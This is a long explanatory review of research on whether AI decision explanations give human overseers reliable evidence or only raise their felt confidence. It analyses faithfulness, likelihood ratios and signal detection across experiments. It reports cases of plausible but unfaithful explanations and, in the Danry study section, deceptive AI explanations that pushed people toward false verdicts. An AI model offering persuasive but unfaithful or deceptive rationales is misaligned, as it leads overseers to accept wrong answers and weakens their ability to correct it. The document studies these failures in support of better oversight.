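# When explanations of AI decisions persuade overseers without being reliable evidence

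## How an explanation can be evidence, and how it can fail to be

Many AI systems supply an explanation with each decision: a paragraph of reasons, a record of intermediate reasoning, or highlights on the parts of the input that counted most. The explanation goes to an overseer, who must accept the decision, reject it or investigate further. Studies in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, have had mixed results on whether they help overseers decide well.

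A bank's credit model might refuse a loan application and explain that the applicant's debts take up 46% of income, two payments were late in the past year, and the current job began four months ago. The explanation is clear and relevant, and roughly what the loan officer reviewing it would have written. The officer must approve or overrule the refusal, and cannot wait three years to see whether the applicant would have repaid. A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis and a tidy account of the symptoms behind it is in much the same position.

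The officer will probably feel surer after reading the explanation. Felt confidence is the confidence an overseer reports or acts on, whether or not the evidence supports it. Justified confidence is the confidence supported by the evidence available to the overseer. An explanation can raise felt confidence without changing justified confidence.

### What overseers get to read

The officer's paragraph could have come from several places, and its wording would not reveal which. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Overseers often see only a summary of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, users never receive the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and many models return no reasoning text by default.

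A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer to account for it, and not necessarily by the system that decided. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used DeepSeek V3 to write arguments for answers given by DeepSeek R1. Highlighted inputs are marked words in a document, regions of a scan or columns of a loan file, often with a weight for each. SHAP, a widely used method, splits a numerical prediction into a base value and one contribution per input feature, which add up to the prediction. Even these explanations can reach the overseer as prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that turn SHAP weights into prose for readers who don't know statistics.

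### The right answer and the real reasons

The officer might take the paragraph as support for two claims. The first is that refusal is the right decision, because this applicant probably would not repay. The second is that the model refused because of the debts, the late payments and the new job. Suppose the model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, but the debts are in fact heavy. Then the refusal may be sound even though the paragraph gives a false account of how the model reached it. In the US, creditors must send refused applicants an adverse action notice listing the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Clinicians have a similar interest in knowing whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant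 evidence.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. They imagined a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. Because the judge takes those reasons to be the model's own, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

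Explanations can easily make an answer seem more or less plausible. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), rationales that language models had written for or against an answer changed how plausible people rated it, even on common-sense questions where they needed little help. Faithfulness is harder to establish. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on the measure used.

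An explanation can be evidence that an answer is right if the reader can check its steps. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary uses Euclid's method: 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147, 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21, and 147 is 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. A reader who knows the method can confirm every line by hand, even though a second model wrote the summary and the first may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out this way.

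In the reverse case, an explanation faithfully describes a bad reason. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from CT images and highlights an artefact outside the lung. If the highlight is accurate, the model relied on a poor reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same point about models' written explanations of their own answers, which can be true to the process even when the answer is wrong.

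Jacovi and Goldberg imagined an extreme case, a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, but users would still do better with them because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers. So whether a convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right depends on how often such explanations accompany right answers and how often they accompany wrong ones.

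### How far a convincing explanation should move an overseer

Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, set it out for people who have to weigh a forensic expert's opinion. In terms of odds, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the overseer's odds that the answer is right before reading the explanation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the overseer finds the explanation convincing if the answer is right, divided by the probability that they find it convincing if the answer is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the fact that the overseer is convinced is no evidence about whether the answer is right.

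Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Overseers find its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, which brings them to about 4.24 to 1 and raises justified confidence from 80% to 81%. Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but overseers find its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation from this model multiplies the odds by 3, which brings them to 12 to 1 and raises justified confidence to 92%. Out of 1,000 answers from each model, overseers would see 890 convincing explanations from the first, 170 of them for wrong answers, and 780 from the second, 60 of them for wrong answers.

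The gap between the two models is wider when an explanation fails to convince. For the model with the ratio of 3, an unconvincing explanation has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.70, so confidence should drop to 36%. For the other model the ratio is 0.10 / 0.15, so an unconvincing explanation is only weak evidence of an error, and confidence should drop only to 73%.

An overseer cannot tell from one convincing paragraph which of these models wrote it, so confidence may rise equally with either. The overseer most needs to know how often wrong answers come with equally good paragraphs, and learning that takes many other cases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read explanations of different lengths and estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people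 tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement of how sure the model was, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored about 75% to 78% on the same measure, so the models had information that people did not get from the explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

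Lukassen and colleagues report a similar gap for prose made from SHAP weights. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks about energy forecasts, yet reported confidence rose, and a control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text was the cause. This evidence is weaker because the judges were language models standing in for readers, and because in the first experiment most of the rise in confidence appeared with the raw figures alone, before prose was added.

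### Better judgment, or more yeses

An overseer who accepts more answers after reading explanations may have become better at recognizing right answers, or just more willing to accept any answer. To tell these apart, researchers sort each decision by whether the answer was right and whether the overseer accepted it. Palod and colleagues did this with high-school graduates who judged answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were right. In each cell below, the first figure is for people who saw only the answer, and the second is for people who also read the model's reasoning trace.

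| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60.4% → 75.0% | 39.6% → 25.0% |
| Wrong answers | 54.2% → 54.0% | 45.8% → 46.0% |

Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as distinct from accepting more answers of both kinds. With traces, overseers' acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while their acceptance of wrong answers (the bottom left cell) stayed at 54%. These figures come from Palod and colleagues, but they do not support the paper's description of traces as persuasive but uninformative, or its claim that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. One-sided post-hoc explanations fit the description better, with acceptance at 74.0% for right answers and 58.0% for wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so the four-point rise on wrong answers could easily be chance.

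Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, gives discrimination and willingness to say yes a number each. Let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

By these formulas, the readers of traces became better at discriminating (d′ rose from about 0.16 to 0.57) but also more willing to accept anything (c fell from −0.18 to −0.39).

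Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found something much closer to a pure shift towards yes. They asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a written justification. The justification raised average acceptance from 76.7% to 87.4% for right answers and from 57.6% to 70.3% for wrong ones. The average c fell by 0.39, while d′ barely changed. Because the judges were AI models, and two of the 14 did not shift, the result doesn't show how large the effect is in people.

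It does show how an accuracy score can hide the problem. Accuracy fell by less than two points in that experiment because the judges also accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones they accepted. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same acceptance rates would raise the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 76%, even though the judges would catch only 30% of the errors instead of 42%.

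Experiments on people have found both patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a language model's explanations raised agreement with right AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised error recovery, which means rejecting a wrong AI answer and giving the right one instead, from 27.5% to 47.5%. The explanations therefore helped people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, although people still failed to recover from more than half of the errors.

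### Three ways to earn confidence

The loan officer doesn't have a likelihood ratio for the explanation. The officer can still have good reason to rely on it if they can check its steps, if explanations of its type have a measured track record, or if it reveals a reason they know is bad.

Fok and Weld's account centres on whether an explanation lets the overseer check the AI's answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit and draws it. Finding a path can take a long time, but the overseer can follow the drawn one in seconds and easily see if it crosses a wall. Small changes to the question can make such a drawing inadequate. If the AI names the nearest of three exits and draws one path, the overseer can confirm that the path works but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that the drawing would help only if it included the best path to each exit. Even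 in the simple maze, the check can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, because a bad path does not prove that no good one exists.

Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 results from earlier studies of people who made decisions with AI explanations. In five, by their reading, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair either didn't do better than both or did so just as well without the explanation. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were out. It is also not always clear which explanations can be verified. They counted written rationales for a logical-reasoning task as impossible to verify, but the LSAT result looks much like readers checking arguments.

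The loan officer can use bank statements to check the debts and late payments that the paragraph cites. But the refusal depends on a further claim, that a person with those debts will default, which the statements can't confirm.

When the officer can't check an explanation any further, test records can help if they measure the right thing. Knowing that the model is right 80% of the time sets the prior odds, but the officer could know that without reading any explanation. (Forensic scientists call this sort of evidence about a method foundational validity.) The explanation gains its own weight as evidence only from tests on cases with known answers, which measure how often people find explanations convincing when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Lund and Iyer object to reducing such tests to the label "validated", because it hides how many tests there were, under what conditions,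 and with what results. The number of tests matters a lot because a method that errs 45% of the time will still get through five tests without a mistake about one time in twenty.

A track record also helps only if people use it, and they use it only partly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied less on an assistant that had given bad advice than on one that had given good advice. But the bad assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time after four errors in a row.

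An explanation that exposes a bad reason mostly lowers confidence in the decision. If the paragraph had cited the applicant's postcode, the officer would have had grounds to stop the refusal. A paragraph that gives no bad reason can raise confidence, but only to the extent that a bad reason would have appeared in it if the model had used one. Its value as evidence therefore depends on faithfulness, which researchers test on the models themselves. Fok and Weld describe two further limits. First, wrong decisions often come with credible reasons, so explanations rarely reveal the error. Second, a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. An overseer who then rejects the answer loses a correct one, and an overseer who hesitates has to solve the problem from scratch.

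Forensic testimony is a close analogy because courts have long dealt with the officer's problem. A lay judge or juror hears a fingerprint examiner explain why two prints match, cannot repeat the comparison, and must decide how much weight to give the explanation. Lund and Iyer insist that listeners must decide this weight for themselves, and that a juror who adopts the examiner's figure for the strength of the evidence has merely deferred. They also warn against judging by the expert's confidence, prestige or years of study, and ask for the expert's results on similar cases with known answers. An overseer who reads a fluent rationale is similarly tempted to judge it by its fluency. The analogy is imperfect because lawyers can cross-examine a witness about past cases, while developers can test a model on far more cases than any examiner could complete.

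## Experiments on lay people judging AI answers with explanations

Most experiments on AI explanations recruit students or online workers rather than professional overseers. Until about 2020, they mostly found that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues noted that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could raise people's scores just by getting them to agree with the AI more often. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong.

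Several later experiments use questions that the AI often gets wrong and count decisions about right and wrong answers separately. For oversight, the most important figure is usually the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts (the wrong-answer acceptance rate), but not every experiment reports it.

### Showing the answer first and the explanation second

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing the answer first and the explanation afterward. (The LSAT figures in the previous section come from an earlier version of the same paper.) Their 27 participants, all master's students with STEM backgrounds, solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight candidates. They gave an answer and rated their confidence from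 1 to 5, then could revise both after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles the explanation was a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the other it was a heatmap of the image regions that most affected DCNet, a vision model trained on such puzzles.

| | Before any AI help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
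| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount (p = .010), with no significant change in accuracy (p = .960).

Splitting the decisions by whether the AI was right adds little. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. These percentages imply 98 decisions with a wrong AI answer and 108 with a right one, so the drop amounts to three decisions. An effect on one kind of answer could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and Cohen and colleagues themselves advise caution about the small sample.

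Participants also had reason to overrate the AI. The researchers told them it had been right about 76% of the time, but it was right in only 52% of those 206 decisions, probably because the analysis covered puzzles on which the participant and the AI had disagreed at first. In such disagreements, participants with the lowest initial confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest.

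Cohen and colleagues then gave ten hard puzzles to each of 100 students, in five groups of 20. One group had no AI help. Each of the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with Claude's explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that DCNet assigned to each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in all four groups. Accuracy was 24.6% for students without AI help and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

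People who read Claude's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, against 37.5% for people who saw DCNet's probabilities. They also agreed with more of the AI's right answers (84.2% against 75.8%), so they may simply have said yes more often. But the test for differences in recovery across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each group, so that the AI got six right and four wrong. The two groups therefore had different errors to catch, made by different models, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot. DCNet also often spread its probabilities over several options, which would have shown people that its answer was uncertain.

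Error recovery is a stricter measure than rejection, because a person who rejects the AI's wrong panel but picks another wrong one has not recovered. A recovery rate of 16.2% therefore does not mean that people accepted the other 83.8% of wrong answers. The paper does not report how often people accepted wrong answers in either puzzle study.

Participants did not make full use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's top option whenever it led the next by more than ten percentage points, and the participant's answer otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

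The LSAT study had a similar design but very different results. It had 80 students in four groups, ten questions each, and an AI (ChatGPT-5) that was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
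| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations was more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. This group was also significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on error recovery is less clear, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. The recovery percentages work out to 38 out of 80 with the explanations and 22 out of 80 without.

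The prompt for these explanations may matter a lot, because it had ChatGPT-5 write a sentence or two on every answer option, describing the option and how it related to the argument. Even when the AI chose wrongly, readers could compare its comment on the right option with its comment on the one it chose. The probabilities were much less useful than in the puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities too.

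Cohen and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. That title fits the staged puzzles, where explanations raised only confidence, but not the LSAT result. They dropped it in revision, and the current subtitle is *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

The entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues had two further groups of about 25 people. One read a summary of the reasoning trace, and the other read a two-sided explanation with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The table gives the paper's acceptance rates and accuracy, as well as d′ (discrimination) and c (lower values mean more willingness to accept any answer), both calculated from the acceptance rates as before.

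| What people read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

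Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that only the two-sided format really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because the reasoning trace gave the same accuracy and a slightly higher d′. Both formats came with about the same gain in discrimination over seeing the answer alone, but the two-sided format, unlike the trace, did not make people more inclined to say yes, as measured by c. That is an advantage wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

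The accuracy column comes from a slightly different count in the paper, so it can be used to check the acceptance rates. Because half the answers were right, the acceptance rate for wrong answers equals 1 plus recall (the share of right answers accepted) minus twice the accuracy. This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided one. So the trace either left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged or raised it by about two points, far less than it raised acceptance of right ones.

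Another claim in the paper conflicts with its results. Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but participants in the other groups came from the same pool.

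The results section contains no significance tests, despite the paper's use of the word "significantly". Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a difference between two groups on either kind has a standard error of roughly seven points. The trace's gain of almost 15 points on right answers is about twice the standard error. The two-sided format's reduction of seven points on wrong answers is about equal to it and could well be chance. The true standard error is probably larger, because this estimate treats the eight judgments that each person made as independent.

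Palod and colleagues also asked people after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Based on counts recovered from the reported percentages, people called the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. For the reasoning trace, the counts were 62 and 51, a ratio of about 1.2. Finding an explanation helpful was therefore almost no evidence that the answer was right, yet people accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not.

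People also rated the one-sided explanations helpful more often than any other format (83% of the time, against 56.5% for traces), although a different model that had played no part in finding the answers wrote them. People reported a feeling of understanding that these explanations could not have justified.

It is unclear why two-sided explanations would help. The paper includes one for a calculus problem that the AI solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but the solution contains none of them. Text like this can make a reader more careful about every answer, but it doesn't locate an error. The format might work better if the model writing the opposing case had to identify a specific faulty step.

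### Persuasive wording, length and expressed certainty

The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. The researchers showed 320 online participants a table of facts about a school student or a person in US census data, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass or the person earned above a certain income. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers preregistered the prediction that accuracy would fall as persuasiveness rose.

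Accuracy barely differed among the four groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was weaker with persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language. People may have found the extreme versions too pushy to believe, and they took much longer to decide after reading them.

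An unplanned analysis suggests that reliance rose for both right and wrong predictions, and by at least as much for the wrong ones. This could explain why accuracy stayed flat. Each choice had two options, and GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time. If explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only about two points, which is easy to miss. If the increase were larger for wrong predictions, the gain would be smaller.

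Participants learned after every choice whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback. Even with this feedback, the explanations apparently made people worse at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones, though the evidence comes only from the unplanned analysis.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and the certainty they expressed. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version, of about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length. There was moderate evidence of no difference in how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones (a Bayes factor of 0.23), which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

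People were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident when it began with "I am sure". These phrases were unrelated to the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the responses where the phrase happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis and not a new test, but it suggests that readers can make good use of a short cue when it is informative about errors.

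The participants in these experiments mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. In the multiple-choice versions, which covered school and professional subjects, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

### Explanations for false verdicts

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) looked at explanations written to support a wrong verdict. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also read a reason for each. An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations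 Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,192 participants because it also includes people who rated trivia statements.

In the published version, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Giving a reason for the wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. So explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Right verdicts moved people towards the truth with or without reasons.

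Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This comparison was not in their registered plan, and it doesn't necessarily show that the deceptive texts were better arguments. Someone who already rates a true headline as true can change their rating much more when the AI disagrees than when it agrees.

People found deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons would not support the verdict even if they were true. A reader can notice this flaw without knowing whether the stated facts are correct. Scores on a test of people's tendency to reflect before answering made no significant difference to how much wrong verdicts swayed them.

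GPT-3 wrote all the explanations, and the researchers kept only the better ones, so the results concern good examples from a very old model. The preprint's trivia set also contains at least one mislabelled item. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The published results cover only the headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.

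### Finding a planted error

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people find errors in a model's reasoning. They took problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering that GPT-5 had solved correctly, and presented its reasoning in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a reusable template filled in for each problem. They inserted a single wrong calculation or false premise into some of the reasoning. Fifty people recruited in university classes had to pick the faulty step or say that there was none.

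People did best with plain steps, locating the planted error 95.5% of the time and raising a false alarm on 7.7% of correct reasoning. With subproblems, they located 90.5% of errors but raised false alarms on 20.8% of correct reasoning. The figures were 57.1% and 19.2% with a plan, and 52.2% and 17.4% with a template.

Participants' preferences did not match these results. The plan was the most popular format overall, with 26% of votes against 22% for plain steps. More people chose subproblems than any other format as the best for locating an error and for evaluating the reasoning critically, although they most often saw nonexistent errors in that format. An overseer's opinion about which explanations are easiest to check is therefore a poor substitute for a test with planted errors.

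The exact ranking is less certain. Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, so the gap in false alarms between plain steps and subproblems depends on a handful of responses. Seeing the same problem repeatedly could also have helped people find errors in the later formats, although the random order should have spread that advantage evenly. Lim and colleagues asked participants to find a faulty step and did not measure whether they would accept a wrong final answer. An overseer who isn't expecting an error may not read as closely.

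### Why explanations helped in some experiments and not others

Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer fits many of these results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each sentence of an explanation against the argument on the page. Readers can check an arithmetic step in the same way. But a plausible explanation of why a student will pass can't show that the student will, however carefully someone reads it. Danry's participants could judge whether a reason supported the verdict, but usually not whether the reason was true.

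The visual puzzles fit less well, because explanations didn't improve accuracy even though all the shapes are on the screen and a participant could in principle check a claim about how they change from one panel to the next. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions takes extra mental effort, whereas an LSAT explanation is in the same form as the question. If so, explanations help only when checking them is easy enough that people do it. The explanations may also have been poor, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the staged study.

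In the entrance-exam experiment, people who said they could not solve a problem were right about the AI's answer 58.9% of the time with the reasoning trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. They may have been able to follow steps they could not have produced, which would fit Fok and Weld's account, or they may have noticed superficial signs of error in the trace. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was highest (80%) with no explanation, though there were few such cases.

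Apart from checking, it may also matter whether an explanation gives readers points to weigh against the AI's answer. The LSAT explanations discussed every option, and the two-sided explanations argued both for and against the AI's answer. The one-sided explanations gave only reasons to agree, and readers accepted more wrong answers. Expert explanations complicate this account, because they also came from material that covered both right and wrong options, yet they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's on the LSAT.

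No experiment here isolates either factor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the task, the model, the style of explanation and the quality of the probabilities between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. A better test would keep the questions and the AI's answers fixed and vary only whether readers can check the explanation. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports another success, with explanations raising accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. But the method's developers ran that test themselves, on 20 volunteers with 12 questions, and the overall gains don't show whether people got better at catching errors.

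Many of the groups had only 20 to 25 people, and most participants had little at stake. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, and the participants who judged GPT-4o's predictions got a flat five dollars. Cohen and colleagues paid more, 10 shekels per correct answer. A loan officer has stronger reasons to read carefully, but also has many other files to review.

The AI's error rate in the main experiments was also far higher than most organisations would tolerate, at 40% in Cohen's comparisons between groups and 50% in Palod's, and this affects which explanation format looks best. If the AI in Palod's experiment were right 95% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, overseers would judge 72% of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 67% with two-sided ones, because one-sided explanations lead them to accept more answers and nearly all the answers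 would be right. Out of 1,000 answers, overseers given one-sided explanations would accept 29 of the 50 wrong ones, compared with 23 for those given two-sided explanations, but they would reject about 60 fewer right ones. In practice, acceptance rates would probably change, since people who rarely see an AI fail may well stop looking for errors.

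## Experiments on professionals who review AI advice

Unlike most participants in the experiments above, professional overseers can often answer the questions they face well on their own. An experienced loan officer may have a view of an applicant before reading the model's reasons, and may know which of those reasons usually matter. Either could protect the officer from a persuasive but unreliable explanation. But professionals also review many cases quickly, and they may find a fluent rationale in the vocabulary of their own field especially persuasive.

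### Screening proposals against the clock

In 2024, MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social entrepreneurs, received 531 entries for a challenge on health equity. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 of them. Screeners saw no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each of five criteria, or the same recommendations with written rationales. Each person worked under two of these conditions.

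Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but only 72 were experts (20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates). Another 113 were undergraduates on a business course, and 43 were students or recent graduates from a leadership programme.

GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals. Screeners' decisions matched its recommendations 54% of the time when they saw no recommendation, 73% when they saw only the recommendation and 75% when they also saw the rationale. Most of the increase therefore came from the recommendation, and the rationale made a clear difference to only one type of advice. MIT Solve's screeners considered three of the criteria objective: whether the proposal had a prototype, addressed the challenge and used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application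 was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table gives the share of proposals that screeners passed, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
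| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, adding its reasons cut the pass rate by a further 11.5 points (p = .006). On objective grounds, the reasons made no significant difference (p = .689). This fits Fok and Weld's idea about checking. A screener can look for a prototype in the application with or without a rationale, but can't settle from the application alone whether it deserves a reviewer's time. The difference may also arise because the recommendation alone had already brought rejections on objective grounds to 82%, which left the rationale little room to add more.

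Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how much advice to reject influenced them, on either type of criterion. With 72 experts, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but a large one should have shown up. The effect of a recommendation with reasons came mainly from the non-experts only when the advice was to pass.

The experts had little time to use what they knew, though. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal, and GPT-4 wrote around 200 words on each of the five criteria. Reading all five rationales would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, not including the time to read the application itself.

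In three of the four sessions, the researchers also counted mouse clicks. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Screeners who clicked more were also more likely to reject proposals on subjective grounds, but only when they saw the recommendation without a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that people without a rationale looked for the problem themselves, while people with one relied on the text. That is plausible, but the clicking may not have caused the decisions, because someone who already disagrees with the AI has a reason to look further.

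These findings don't establish that the extra rejections were mistakes, which would require an outside standard. In a supplementary analysis based on external judges' ratings, screeners with bare recommendations picked better proposals than both other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later conference paper by the same researchers, reports that both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners. The 2026 version that Wright quotes reports an improvement only from the bare recommendations. The versions therefore differ on whether screeners who read rationales did better than unaided screeners, but none reports that rationales improved on bare recommendations.

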